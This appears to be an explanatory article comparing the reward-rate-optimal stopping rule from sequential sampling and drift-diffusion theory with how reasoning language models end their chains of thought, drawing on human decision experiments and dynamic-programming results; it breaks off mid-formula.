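# Does the reward-rate-optimal stopping rule predict when reasoning models should stop thinking?

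## What the stopping rule says and how a reasoning model stops

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long text, called a chain of thought, between the question and its final answer. It writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose a model has written 1,000 tokens about a mathematics problem and has a tentative answer with a 60% chance of being right. It can give that answer now, or it can write another 1,000 tokens, which would on average raise the chance to 75%. If only accuracy mattered, the model should continue for as long as more tokens would improve its chance. Whether the extra tokens are worth writing depends on what else the model could use them for.

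Statisticians and psychologists studied how to decide when to stop gathering evidence long before language models existed. Sequential sampling theory, which grew out of statistical work during the Second World War, covers cases where the evidence arrives piece by piece. One of its rules is to stop at the point that maximizes reward per unit of time. The question is whether that rule also predicts when a language model should end its chain of thought.

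### What ends a chain of thought

*The Zero-Step Thinking* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual format, in which the model receives the question and a marker that opens the thinking, then generates its thoughts, a marker that closes them, and a conclusion. The closing marker is an ordinary token, so the model assigns it a probability at each step, along with every other possible next token, and thinking ends when sampling picks it. Nothing in this mechanism computes the value of further thought. Any ability to stop at the right time comes from training, which makes the closing marker more or less probable.

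Sometimes a model never produces the marker. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) found that the small models Qwen3-4B and Qwen3.5-4B kept reasoning on a non-trivial share of prompts until they filled the available space. Its evaluators limited thinking to 32,000 tokens, after which the serving software ended the thinking phase.

A limit of that kind still leaves room for an answer, but a cap on total output may not. OpenAI warns developers that a request can reach its cap before any visible text appears, so the customer pays for reasoning and gets no answer. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* distinguishes a hard cap on output from an "effort" setting, which is soft guidance on how much to think. Both companies bill thinking tokens as output tokens.

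The remaining possibility is early exit, in which an outside rule ends the chain of thought before the model does. *ThinkBrake* (2025) compares the log probability of the closing marker with that of the most likely other token at each sentence boundary, and inserts the marker once the gap is small enough. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (Guan, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares early exit with two cruder policies. Routing decides beforehand whether the model thinks fully or not at all, and a fixed budget limits the tokens for each question to a number set beforehand. With perfect hindsight and the same average token use, early exit must do at least as well as fixed budgets, which must do at least as well as routing, because each policy's options include those of the cruder one. This doesn't establish how much of the advantage remains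 without hindsight.

### Reading confidence from a cut chain

Rules that monitor the chain usually track answer confidence, the probability a model gives its leading answer when made to stop reasoning and answer. *Conformal Thinking* (2026) measures this in a typical way, by appending the words "Final Answer" and the opening of an answer box to the chain so far and letting the model fill the box with its most probable tokens. If those tokens have probabilities p₁, …, p_L, the score is the average of their logarithms, which is equivalent to using the geometric mean (p₁ × … × p_L)^(1/L). Averaging keeps long answers from scoring lower merely because they are long. Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, force an answer every 512 tokens on a side branch, so the main chain continues undisturbed.

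Multiple-choice questions make the reading simpler, because the probabilities of the option letters are enough. Ding, Yang and Liu (2026) also point out in *ThinkJev* that a chain cut after *t* tokens is the same text that a budget of *t* tokens would have produced, so a single chain gives the answer under every budget. On 8,359 test decisions, Qwen3.5-27B's accuracy was 61.8% with no thinking, 62.7% after 256 tokens, 68.9% after 512, 77.4% after 1,024 and 81.4% after 2,048.

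The model's raw confidence is harder to interpret than its accuracy because the model becomes more overconfident the longer it thinks. Ding and colleagues had to divide its raw scores by 1.61 at zero tokens, and by 4.07 after the full thought, to make the probabilities match the observed accuracy. An uncorrected confidence of 0.9 therefore corresponds to lower accuracy late in a chain than early in it.

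A forced answer can also reflect whatever came last in the chain. Zhou, Rong and Lin inserted a false correction into a small model's reasoning at 90 points where it already had the right answer. An answer forced immediately afterwards was right only 32.2% of the time, but when the model was allowed to continue, it ended with the right answer 93.6% of the time. The forced answer is the right thing to measure if the model is about to be stopped, but a poor guide to what it will conclude if it continues.

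### Evidence, thresholds and the speed-accuracy trade-off

In this theory, evidence is anything that changes the probability that a candidate answer is correct. It is convenient to measure evidence in log odds, the natural logarithm of the probability of being right divided by the probability of being wrong, because independent pieces of evidence then add. A probability of 0.5 gives log odds of 0, 0.9 gives about 2.2, and 0.99 gives about 4.6. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right and passes a check that right answers pass three times as often as wrong ones, its odds rise from 1.5 to 4.5 and its probability of being right rises to 82%. Passing a second, independent check of the same quality raises the probability to 93%.

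A threshold is the level of evidence at which deliberation stops. Bogacz, Brown and colleagues (2006), in *The Physics of Optimal Decision Making*, describe the standard laboratory case, in which an observer watches moving dots, some drifting together and the rest at random, and reports the common direction. The evidence at each moment is noisy, which creates a speed-accuracy trade-off. A higher threshold makes decisions slower but more accurate, because the noise has more time to average out.

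The best-known rule for the task is the sequential probability ratio test (SPRT), in which the observer adds up the log likelihood ratios and decides when the sum reaches one of two fixed limits. For given error rates, no other test needs fewer observations on average. This result doesn't determine where to set the limits, and therefore how accurate to be. Setting them requires a goal that puts time and accuracy on one scale, such as reward rate.

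### Reward rate as a price on time

Reward rate is expected reward divided by expected total time, including the time between decisions. In the table's example, a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong answer earns 0, and time is measured in thousands of tokens. Each question has an overhead equivalent to 2 thousand tokens for reading the prompt, writing out the answer and loading the next question. The accuracies are invented, and they rise more slowly as thinking continues.

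| Thinking (thousand tokens) | Accuracy | Total time with overhead | Reward rate per thousand | Accuracy minus 0.20 per thousand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 2 | 0.150 | −0.10 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 3 | 0.200 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 4 | 0.188 | −0.05 |
| 3 | 0.82 | 5 | 0.164 | −0.18 |
| 4 | 0.85 | 6 | 0.142 | −0.35 |

The rate peaks at 1 thousand tokens, where the model gets 0.20 right answers per thousand tokens. So the model in the opening example should answer now. Another thousand tokens would raise its accuracy by 15 points, or 0.15 right answers on average, but the same tokens would yield 0.20 if spent on other questions at the best achievable rate.

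That comparison is the whole rule, as the last column shows. When 0.20 is subtracted from accuracy for each thousand tokens, the best stopping point is again 1 thousand tokens. The two methods agree in general. Let R be the expected reward of a stopping policy, T its expected total time, and ρ the highest value of R/T that any policy reaches. Then every policy has R/T ≤ ρ, so R − ρT ≤ 0, with equality only for policies that reach the maximum. Any policy that maximises the ratio therefore also maximises the difference. ρ is the opportunity cost of time, the reward that the same time would earn on other questions.

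The right token penalty equals the best rate, which nobody knows until they have found the best policy. It can be found by trial and error, using each resulting rate as the next penalty. With a penalty of 0.10, the best length in the table is 2 thousand tokens, which gives a rate of 0.1875. With a penalty of 0.1875, the best length is 1 thousand tokens, which gives a rate of 0.20. With a penalty of 0.20, the best length is still 1 thousand tokens, so the search ends.

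The best thinking length depends heavily on overhead. Raising overhead from 2 to 4 thousand tokens raises the best length to 2 thousand tokens, because a question that takes more overhead to start is worth more work once begun. If overhead falls below 1 thousand tokens, the best policy is to answer without thinking at all, guessing right 30% of the time and moving on quickly. This policy works well for collecting right answers if wrong ones only waste time, but it is terrible if they do other harm. Adding a penalty for errors to the reward fixes this.

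In *When More Thinking Hurts*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) forced DeepSeek-R1-32B to think for set lengths on 60 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. Accuracy was 28.2% at 500 tokens, 37.8% at 2,000, 46.5% at 4,000, 53.8% at 8,000, 55.8% at 12,000 and 54.9% at 16,000. The final drop is equivalent to about half a problem out of 60, which is too small to support a conclusion. Among these lengths, the reward rate is highest at 500 tokens if the overhead is 2,000 tokens, and at 4,000 if the overhead is 10,000. Both are well below the 12,000 tokens at which accuracy was highest.

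The curve from Ding and colleagues poses a different problem because it is nearly flat for the first 256 tokens and steep afterwards. Assuming an overhead of 6,000 tokens and that each budget is fully spent, the best rate is about 0.11 per thousand tokens, reached at 1,024 tokens. But a rule that looked only one checkpoint ahead would see a gain of 0.9 points for 256 tokens, which is less than those tokens would earn at the best rate, and would stop before the model began thinking. The rule should instead look at the best continuation, however long, and compare its gain with what the same number of tokens would earn at the best rate.

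The table should use accuracy averaged over all questions at each budget, including those already finished. Many published plots of accuracy against length average only over the chains still running at each length, so they should not be used in this calculation. Easy questions finish early, so the remaining questions are increasingly hard ones. For one 1.5-billion-parameter model, Zhou, Rong and Lin found that accuracy among unfinished chains fell by 8.3 points between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens, even though the answers of the chains that kept going improved by 8.5 points.

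The table also uses the same thinking length for every question. A policy that measures confidence during thinking can stop sooner on some questions than on others. The argument about ρ doesn't depend on how a policy sets the stopping point, so it applies to this policy too.

### When a rate is the right goal

Maximising the reward rate makes sense when machine time is scarce. For example, a company may have fixed hardware and a queue of questions that never empties. Each second it spends on one question is then unavailable for the next, and its reward rate is the number of right answers it produces per hour.

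If the queue sometimes empties, the goal changes. *Queueing-Aware Optimization of Reasoning Tokens for Accuracy-Latency Trade-offs in LLM Servers* (Ozbas and Bastopcu, 2026) models a single server whose time per question is a fixed overhead plus a fixed time per token. Questions arrive at random, slowly enough that the server keeps up. Every question eventually gets an answer, so longer thinking delays answers but doesn't reduce how many questions are answered. The added delay rises steeply with load. If all questions take equally long, the paper's formula implies that one more second of work on each adds 1.5 seconds to the average wait when the server is busy half the time, and about 50 seconds when it is busy nine-tenths of the time. Longer thinking therefore still has a downside, but its size depends on the load and on how much the operator minds delay.

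Real servers also work on many questions at once. Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez (2026), in *Late but Valuable*, raised the number of simultaneous requests to one graphics processor from 8 to 56. Total output roughly tripled, from 140 to 438 tokens per second, while the speed of each thinking answer halved. For such a server, the time in the reward rate should be a question's share of the server's capacity, because using wall-clock time would count the same second once for every question in the batch.

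For a customer who pays by the token and can buy as many as they like, *Keep, Customize, or Exit* (Gundogan, Turkmen and Bastopcu, 2026) defines utility as the value of accuracy minus the token bill and a waiting cost. If the accuracy curve flattens exponentially, the customer should buy reasoning until the value of the next token's accuracy gain falls to its price plus its waiting cost, and should buy none if the first token's gain is worth no more than that. The fixed overhead affects whether the service is worth using, but not how much reasoning to buy. With the accuracies in the table, someone who values a right answer at one dollar and pays five cents per thousand tokens would buy 3 thousand tokens whatever the overhead, because the third thousand adds seven cents' worth of accuracy and the fourth adds only three.

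Hard deadlines fit neither scheme. In the graphics-processor experiment, a laboratory step was due after 45 seconds, and a preset fallback action replaced any late answer. As load rose, the share of thinking answers that were valid and on time fell from 79.2% to 1.4%. A constant penalty per second cannot represent such a deadline, because delay loses nothing before it and the answer's entire value over the fallback after it.

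### Three claims to keep apart

The first claim, that the rule gives the point at which models *should* stop, follows in principle from the algebra above if the goal is to maximize reward rate. In practice, it is hard to forecast what further thinking would gain on a given question. *OS-Pruner* (2026), which treats shortening a chain of thought as an optimal-stopping problem, suggests that this can be done to some extent. It cut the reasoning of one 7-billion-parameter model by 59.3% on grade-school arithmetic, with a loss of 0.7 points, but by only 6.9% on AIME, where extra thinking is worth more.

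Whether models *already* stop this way is a separate question, and the evidence so far suggests they don't. Guan and colleagues cut chains from six models at many points and found that 64.3% of thinking tokens came after accuracy had first reached its peak. Any rule that penalises extra tokens would count these as waste. But the figure overstates what a real rule could save, because finding the peak requires the full chain and the answer key, and picking the highest of many noisy estimates exaggerates the peak accuracy. *Settle* (2026) uses a stricter measure: the first point after which the answer stays right at every later reading. About 88% of Qwen3-4B's chains on a set of 500 mathematics problems had such a point before the end, typically about a fifth of the way through. *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?* (2026) attributes the late stopping to the way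 current systems sample tokens, and argues that models may be better able to tell when to stop than their output shows.

The third claim, that the best threshold always falls as time passes within a decision, is false even for the moving dots. When every decision has the same known difficulty, the best threshold is constant. A collapsing threshold, one that falls with time, can be best when difficulty varies and the decider does not know how hard the current question is. A model that holds its threshold steady is therefore not necessarily breaking the rule.

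## Decisions of one known difficulty and the constant threshold

The best threshold is constant when the observer knows in advance how hard the decision will be. In the moving-dots task, difficulty is constant if the same share of dots moves together on every trial. The observer presses a key for left or right whenever ready. After some practice, the observer knows how informative the display is, and only the direction is unknown.

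### Why elapsed time doesn't matter

*Overcoming Indecision by Changing the Decision Boundary* (Malhotra, Leslie and colleagues, 2017) uses a simplified task in which each observation is either +1 or −1. If +1 comes up 60% of the time when the true answer is "up" and 40% of the time when it is "down", each +1 multiplies the odds on "up" by 1.5 and each −1 divides them by 1.5, so only the lead of one count over the other matters. A lead of 2 for +1 gives odds of 2.25, or a 69% chance that "up" is right, whether the observer has seen six +1s and four −1s or 51 +1s and 49 −1s.

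Both observers also face the same future, because the next observation will be equally informative for both. The second has spent ten times as long, but stopping won't recover that time. If a lead of 2 is enough to stop after ten observations, it's also enough after a hundred. This argument depends on knowing the 60% figure. To someone who didn't know it, a count of 51 to 49 would suggest that the observations were nearly uninformative.

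### What the SPRT is optimal for

Stopping at a fixed lead is an example of the sequential probability ratio test (SPRT). According to *Optimizing reward rate in two alternative choice tasks*, by Moehlis, Brown and colleagues, Abraham Wald in the United States and George Barnard in Britain developed the test independently during the Second World War, and Alan Turing's group used it against the German navy's Enigma code.

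Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that, given a maximum error probability for each of the two hypotheses, the SPRT that exactly meets both limits needs the fewest observations on average, whichever hypothesis is true. The comparison is with all tests that stay within those limits and need a finite number of observations on average.

In the 60/40 task, an SPRT that stops at a lead of 8 has an error rate of 3.8% and takes 37 observations on average. A test with a fixed number of observations would need about 76 for the same error rate. The SPRT is faster on average because it stops early when the evidence is clear, but an unlucky run can still take more than 76 observations.

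The proof assigns a loss to each kind of error and to each observation. For any SPRT and any prior probability of the two hypotheses, we can choose these losses so that the SPRT has the lowest expected total loss of any procedure. A procedure that made no more errors and used fewer observations on average would have a lower expected total loss, so no such procedure can exist.

The theorem assumes two hypotheses, independent observations, and a known probability of each observation under each hypothesis.

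It also reduces the search for the highest reward rate to finding the best height for the threshold. Moehlis and colleagues take any decision procedure with the same error rate for both answers and replace it with the SPRT that has that error rate. The observer is right as often as before and takes no longer on average, so the reward rate can't fall.

### From single observations to continuous evidence

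As the observations become smaller and more frequent, the running total approaches the drift-diffusion model. In a short time dt, the total changes by a steady amount A·dt, the drift, plus Gaussian noise with variance c²·dt. The observer answers when the total reaches an upper or lower threshold, each equally far from zero. Bogacz and colleagues cite some physical evidence for this model from recordings of monkeys that answered by moving their eyes. The activity of certain neurons rose during the decision, and the time at which it reached a fixed level predicted the response.

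Two quantities determine how the model performs. One is the squared signal-to-noise ratio, a = (A/c)², which is high for easy displays. The other is the normalized threshold z, the height of the threshold divided by the drift. It is measured in seconds, and equals the time the evidence would take to reach the threshold if there were no noise. Then

error rate = 1 / (1 + exp(2az))

mean decision time = z · tanh(az).

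The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1. When az is large, the drift dominates and the decision takes about z seconds. When az is small, noise usually carries the total to one of the thresholds much sooner.

The threshold is 2az in log odds, so an observer who stops there is right with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−2az)). With a single known difficulty, every decision therefore ends at the same confidence, however long it took.

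### Finding the best threshold

Let D₀ be the time that each trial takes apart from the decision itself, including seeing the display, pressing the key and waiting for the next trial. An experimenter may add a penalty delay P after each error. If e is the error rate, the reward rate is (1 − e) divided by (decision time + D₀ + eP). It is easier to work with the inverse, the average time per right answer. Substituting the two formulas and writing D for D₀ + P gives

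time per right answer = z + D₀ + (D − z) · exp(−2az).

Raising the threshold increases the first term, because decisions take longer, and shrinks the last, because fewer trials end in error. Setting the derivative with respect to z to zero gives the condition for the best threshold:

exp(2az) − 1 = 2a(D − z).

As z increases from zero, the left side rises from zero and the right side falls from 2aD, so they meet exactly once.

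D₀ now appears only as part of D. An observer should therefore use the same threshold whether the wait is two seconds after every trial or half a second with another 1.5 seconds after errors, even though the second arrangement yields a higher reward rate.

The table gives the solutions for D = 3 seconds, with no penalty for errors.

| a (per second) | Best z (seconds) | Mean decision time (seconds) | Error rate | Confidence at stopping | Right answers per minute |
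|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (easy) | 0.202 | 0.20 | 2% | 98% | 18.5 |
| 1 (medium) | 0.836 | 0.57 | 16% | 84% | 14.1 |
| 0.1 (hard) | 1.393 | 0.19 | 43% | 57% | 10.7 |

On the hard display, the observer should look for about a fifth of a second and then answer, with little more than an even chance of being right. Waiting for 95% confidence and guessing without looking are both worse. Waiting would take 13 seconds on average and yield only 3.5 right answers per minute, while guessing would yield 10.

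### Harder decisions call for less confidence

The condition becomes clearer when it is written in terms of the log-odds threshold, L = 2az:

exp(L) + L − 1 = 2aD.

The left side always rises with L, so the best confidence depends only on the product of a and the delay D, and rises with it. At a = 1, the observer should stop at 69% confidence if D is 1 second, 84% if it is 3 seconds, 95% if it is 10 and 98% if it is 30.

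Some accounts describe the best threshold as highest at intermediate difficulty because they measure it as a raw total, such as the lead of +1s over −1s. If the noise stays the same, the best total first rises and then falls as the display becomes harder. But each unit of the total also becomes weaker evidence, and the probability of being correct at the best threshold falls throughout. A language model's answer confidence corresponds to this probability, so the rule predicts that a model should accept lower confidence on harder questions.

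### Time is longest at intermediate difficulty

Unlike confidence, decision time is short for both the easy display and the hard one, and longest in between. Bogacz and colleagues show that the longest decisions should take about 20% of D on average and have an error rate of about 18%. With D = 3 seconds, the peak is close to the medium row of the table.

Clearer evidence lets the observer reach any given level of confidence sooner, which shortens decisions. But it also makes each further moment of looking more informative, so it is worth waiting for higher confidence, which lengthens them. On very hard displays the second effect is stronger, so slightly clearer evidence makes the observer look for longer.

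The inverted U also appears when the observer isn't maximizing a rate. *Speed, Accuracy, and Complexity* (Gonçalves, 2024) studies an observer who loses a fixed amount for each unit of time, much as a customer pays for each token. As problems become more complex, accuracy falls steadily, while expected time rises to a single peak and then falls. When both time and errors are penalized, Bogacz and colleagues put the peak at an error rate of about 13.5%. If avoiding an error is worth 10 seconds of looking, decisions at the peak should take about 1.4 seconds on average.

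Gonçalves extends the result beyond the drift-diffusion model to a broad class of problems in which information is costly. The argument assumes that complexity multiplies the cost of information and that time is proportional to total cost. Under these assumptions, time still rises and falls as complexity increases, though a single peak requires further conditions. The second assumption is fairly natural for a chain of thought, where each token takes about the same compute. The first is harder to defend, because a difficult problem may require a missing idea rather than more of the same evidence.

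By the same analysis, response time is a poor measure of ability. In Gonçalves's model, a more able person finds effort less taxing and always chooses better, but is faster than others on simple problems and slower on complex ones, where others give up sooner. A fast response can therefore mean either that the person found the problem easy or that they gave up on it.

An observer who stopped at the same confidence at every difficulty would show no inverted U. With L fixed, mean decision time is proportional to 1/a, so it keeps growing as the display gets harder. If a reasoning model's chains also keep getting longer right up to problems it can't solve, the model is behaving more like this observer than like one maximizing reward rate. This comparison is only fair if the model can tell how hard a problem is, since an observer who can't has no way to set a different threshold for each difficulty.

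### Starting with a favourite

So far both directions have been equally likely. If the observer knows that 70% of displays move right, the evidence should start at the corresponding log odds, 0.85 in favour of "right", instead of at zero. The best thresholds move only slightly closer together.

If the prior is strong enough, the starting point is already beyond the threshold, and the observer should answer without looking at the display. Moehlis and colleagues give a formula by which a 90% prior is strong enough when the product of a and D is below about 6. So at a = 1, an observer with that prior should look only if D exceeds about 6 seconds.

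Bogacz and colleagues checked the starting points against three older experiments. People's estimated starting points were closer to the log prior odds than to the value an earlier theory had proposed, which was half as large. The difference was statistically significant in one of the three data sets.

### Do people reach the best threshold?

Gold and Shadlen (2002), in *Banburismus and the Brain*, linked the decision rule in such tasks to the rate of reward, and later experimenters tested whether people set their thresholds to maximize it. Bogacz, Hu and colleagues (2010) tested this most directly in *Do humans produce the speed–accuracy trade-off that maximizes reward rate?* In their first experiment, 20 adults judged displays in which 11% of the dots moved together. They earned one cent for each right answer, and the top earner received another $100. Each block lasted seven minutes regardless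 of how many trials participants completed, so slow decisions reduced their earnings.

The delay between trials was 0.5, 1 or 2 seconds, depending on the block. In a fourth condition it was 0.5 seconds, with another 1.5 seconds after errors. Participants knew that the delays varied but not how long they were.

As the theory predicts, participants as a group were slower and more accurate when the delay was longer. After adjustment for each person's average, the correlation with delay was −0.53 for error rate and 0.29 for response time. However, both measures differed significantly between the constant 2-second delay and the 1.5-second error penalty, where the theory predicts identical behavior. Across this experiment and a second one, in which participants judged whether stars filled more or less than half of an array, people were on average slower and more accurate than would have maximized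 their reward rate.

The 30–50% of participants who earned the most satisfied all the predictions. Bogacz and colleagues conclude that a substantial minority find the best threshold. This is plausible, but selecting people by earnings partly builds in the result, because a good threshold helps raise earnings. In the first experiment the subgroup would also be only six to ten people, so the lack of a clear difference between two conditions would be weak evidence that they don't differ.

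Practice seems to bring people closer to the optimum. Balci, Simen and colleagues (2011), in *Acquisition of decision making criteria*, trained people extensively on displays of several signal qualities. Early on, participants favoured accuracy at the expense of reward. That bias shrank greatly with practice, though they still fell short of the optimum. The 2010 experiment had only five paid blocks, or 35 minutes of testing, so some of the caution it measured may have been due to inexperience.

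Other studies find people adjusting in the right direction. *Of monkeys and men* cites Simen and colleagues (2009) among studies whose fitted thresholds were consistent with maximizing reward rate. In *Human decision-makers terminate evidence accumulation using flexible decision rules* (2026), participants had 600 steps per block to use for starting trials and gathering evidence. Right answers earned them coins, wrong ones lost them coins or steps, and they changed their decision rules as these rewards and penalties changed. Taylor, Brown and Evans (2025), in *People are at least as good at optimizing reward rate*, found that people do at least as well when a block has a fixed number of trials as when it has a fixed duration.

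### Why people are too cautious

One explanation is that people dislike being wrong, whatever it does to their earnings. Even a moderate dislike has a large effect. In the medium row of the table, if each error feels as bad as a right answer feels good, the best mean decision time doubles from 0.57 to 1.14 seconds, and the error rate falls from 16% to 7%. Someone with this preference would look far too slow to an experimenter who counted only right answers.

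This explanation is hard to test, because some weight on errors will fit almost any single combination of speed and accuracy. Bogacz and colleagues therefore compare people across several conditions, using the same weight for all of them. The practice effect that Balci and colleagues observed suggests that dislike of errors is at most part of the answer, since a fixed preference wouldn't fade as people learned the task.

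Caution can also be a sensible response to uncertainty about where the best threshold is. Moehlis and colleagues prove that setting the threshold slightly too high lowers the reward rate less than setting it too low by the same amount. In the medium row, raising z by 0.4 seconds lowers the reward rate by 3.3%, while reducing it by 0.4 seconds lowers the rate by 5.9%. Anyone unsure of the optimum should therefore aim a little above it. One likely source of this uncertainty is timing, because people have to judge how long trials and delays last to know their reward rate. Balci and colleagues found that uncertainty about time could account for the gap that remained after practice.

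The same asymmetry slows learning. Above the optimum, the reward rate changes little as the threshold moves, so a person who is too cautious gets only a weak signal to speed up. At one cent per right answer, the 3.3% loss in the example is less than half a cent per minute. In an earlier experiment that Bogacz and colleagues review, people who had to balance the cost of evidence against the cost of errors took hundreds of trials to approach the best threshold.

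Most of these estimates come from fitting a drift-diffusion model with a constant threshold to people's answers and response times. *Of monkeys and men* points out that such fits do not show how people would compare with the optimum if their thresholds actually changed during a decision. A changing threshold may be hard to detect from earnings, because it might raise the reward rate only slightly.

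## Decisions of mixed difficulty and the changing threshold

The argument for a constant threshold assumes that the difficulty is known, but a reasoning model usually doesn't know how hard a question is when it starts. Someone watching moving dots doesn't know either if the share of dots that move together varies from trial to trial. When difficulty is mixed, the observer has to infer both the answer and the difficulty from the same evidence, and the time already spent is a clue to the difficulty.

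### Why time becomes informative

Malhotra, Leslie and colleagues (2017), in *Time-varying decision boundaries*, mix two kinds of question in the +1/−1 task. In half of the questions, +1 comes up 70% of the time if the answer is "up" and 30% if it is "down". In the other half, +1 and −1 are equally likely whatever the answer. The observer knows these proportions but not which kind of question they are facing.

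Suppose the first 10 observations are five +1s and five −1s. Any given sequence of these has a probability of 0.5¹⁰ in a coin-flip question and 0.7⁵ × 0.3⁵ in an informative one. The second probability is 0.418 times the first. The two kinds of question were equally likely at the start, so the chance that this one is informative is now 0.418 / 1.418, or 29%. After 20 observations split evenly, it is 15%.

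A lead also becomes weaker evidence as time passes. The table follows from the same calculation for an observer with a lead of 4.

| Observations so far | Chance that the question is informative | Chance that the leading answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 67% | 81% |
| 10 | 54% | 75% |
| 20 | 33% | 65% |
| 40 | 8% | 54% |

An observer who knew the question was informative would be 97% sure in every row. To an observer who didn't know this, a lead of 4 after 40 observations would look much like the result of flipping a fair coin.

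The same thing happens with continuous evidence. *Notes on Normative Solutions to the Speed-Accuracy Trade-Off in Perceptual Decision-Making* (Drugowitsch, 2015) lets the drift vary between questions with a Gaussian distribution of mean zero and variance σ². If the noise has a variance of 1 per unit of time, the probability that the drift is positive, given a running total X at time t, is Φ(X / √(1/σ² + t)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With σ² = 1, an observer needs a total of 2.6 at t = 3 to be 90% sure, but 6.4 at t = 24. If all questions had the same known difficulty, the same total would be enough at both times.

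### How the Bellman equation sets the threshold

Drugowitsch, Moreno-Bote and colleagues (2012), in *The Cost of Accumulating Evidence in Perceptual Decision Making*, found the best threshold for such mixtures by dynamic programming, a method that starts at the end of a decision and works backwards. Let g be the probability that "up" is right given the evidence so far, and t the time spent on the question. As before, D₀ is the time apart from the decision, P the extra delay after an error and ρ the best reward rate. V(g, t) is the value of the observer's position compared with starting a new question. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, then

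V(g, t) = max { g − ρ(D₀ + (1 − g)P), (1 − g) − ρ(D₀ + gP), E[V(g′, t + dt)] − ρ dt }.

The three entries are the values of answering "up", answering "down", and looking for another moment dt. Answering "up" earns the reward with probability g, minus ρ for each unit of time in the delay before the next question. Looking earns no immediate reward and moves the observer to a new probability, g′. Its value is the value at g′, averaged over the possible observations, minus ρ dt. Drugowitsch and colleagues also allow a direct penalty for looking, such as effort, which this version leaves out.

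This is an average-reward Bellman equation. It makes the same comparison as the token penalty in the first section, but does so at every moment of the decision and accounts for every possible continuation. At any time, looking is worth more than answering when g is near 0.5, and less when g is near 0 or 1. The threshold is the value of g at which looking and answering are worth the same.

To solve the equation, Drugowitsch and colleagues assume that the observer must answer by some very late time, when V is the value of the better answer. They then step backwards 5 milliseconds at a time, calculating V for 500 values of g at each step. Since ρ is unknown, they start with a guess and adjust it until V(½, 0) = 0, because V is measured relative to starting a new question. If V(½, 0) is positive, the guess was too low.

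Time t matters in the equation because it affects the likely next value of g, written g′. When the difficulty is known, the possible values of g′ depend only on g, so the threshold stays constant over time. When difficulty varies, an observer who reaches the same g later is more likely to be facing a hard question, and the next observation will probably change g less. Another observation is therefore worth less, so the threshold moves towards 0.5.

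Malhotra and colleagues show that once the observer knows the current lead and the time, not having reached the threshold yet gives no further information about the question's difficulty. For a question of given difficulty, every path to the same lead in the same number of observations is equally likely. Ruling out the paths that would have crossed the threshold earlier therefore doesn't change the odds that the question is easy rather than hard.

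In the mixture of informative questions and coin flips, with a delay of 150 observations between questions, the best policy earns about 4.5 right answers per 1,000 observations. Another observation is therefore worth making if it raises the chance of being right by more than about 0.45 percentage points. When the counts are level, another observation raises that chance by 20 points if the question is informative and by nothing if it is a coin flip. If the counts are level after 20 observations, the chance that the question is informative is 15%, so the expected gain is 3 points and the observer should continue. If they are still level after 44 observations, that chance has fallen to 2.1% and the expected gain to 0.42 points, so the observer should guess and move on.

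### Falling, level and rising thresholds

For this mixture, Malhotra and colleagues found that the best threshold starts at a lead of 4 and reaches zero at the 44th observation. They proved that the threshold must eventually reach zero whenever some of the questions are coin flips. How far the threshold falls depends heavily on how hard the hard questions are. If +1 comes up 52% or 55% of the time in the hard questions instead of 50%, the threshold falls much less. At 60%, it doesn't fall at all during the first 50 observations.

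In general, the observer should start with a compromise between the best thresholds for the two difficulties and move towards the one for hard questions as time passes. The best lead for a known difficulty is largest at intermediate difficulty, so the best lead for hard questions can be smaller or larger than the one for easy questions. The threshold in a mixture can therefore fall or rise. The table gives the best leads that Malhotra and colleagues calculated for four cases, all with a delay of 150 observations. The confidence figures follow from Bayes' rule, first for an observer who reaches the lead as soon as possible and then for one who reaches it after about 45 observations.

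| How often +1 comes up when "up" is right | Best lead early | Best lead late | Confidence early | Confidence late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% in every question | 5 | 5 | 99% | 99% |
| 70% or 50% | 4 | 0 | 81% | 50% |
| 70% or 60% | 5 | 5 | 95% | 90% |
| 95% or 60% | 4 | 6 | 97% | 92% |

In the last case, four +1s in a row are strong evidence, because they probably come from an easy question. Once a few −1s have appeared, the question is almost certainly hard, and the observer needs a larger lead to be reasonably sure.

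Confidence falls with time in all three mixtures, even where the lead stays level or rises. In all three, a rule applied to a language model's answer confidence would therefore accept less certain answers after long deliberation.

Mixtures of more than two difficulties can produce a lead that rises, stays level for a while and then falls. Delays between questions affect the threshold in the same way as when difficulty is known. Drugowitsch notes that if the reliability of the evidence also fluctuates within a question, the threshold depends on the observer's current estimate of that reliability as well.

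When difficulty is mixed, the observer should also give more weight over time to the favourite, the answer that is right more often. Suppose "up" is right in 70% of questions of both kinds, and the observer has seen two more observations for "down" than for "up". If those are the only two observations, "up" still has a 52% chance of being right. If the lead is the same after 20 observations, "up" has a 64% chance, because the observations are probably coin flips and the lead is probably noise. Malhotra and colleagues find that the best thresholds shift further towards the favourite as time passes, until the observer should sometimes choose it even when more observations point the other way. When all questions have the same known difficulty, the shift is constant.

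They also consider an observer who can skip a question in return for a shorter delay. When all questions are equally hard, skipping never helps, since the next question will need as much work. In the mixture with coin flips, if the delay after skipping is 20 observations instead of 150, the observer should skip after a long wait with little or no lead. If the delay is 40, the observer should guess instead, since even a guess is right half the time.

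### How fast the threshold falls

Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki (2018), in *Speed, Accuracy, and the Optimal Timing of Choices*, study a chooser who doesn't know how much either of two options is worth. The chooser starts with a Gaussian belief about each value and watches noisy signals whose average rates of change equal the true values. The payoff is the value of the chosen option minus a constant c for each unit of time spent deciding. The
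 choice is harder when the two values are closer, but a mistake then loses less.

Fudenberg and colleagues prove that the best threshold on the difference between the two accumulated signals approaches zero, eventually at the rate 1/t. When t is large, the threshold is close to

1 / (2c(1/σ₀² + t/α²)),

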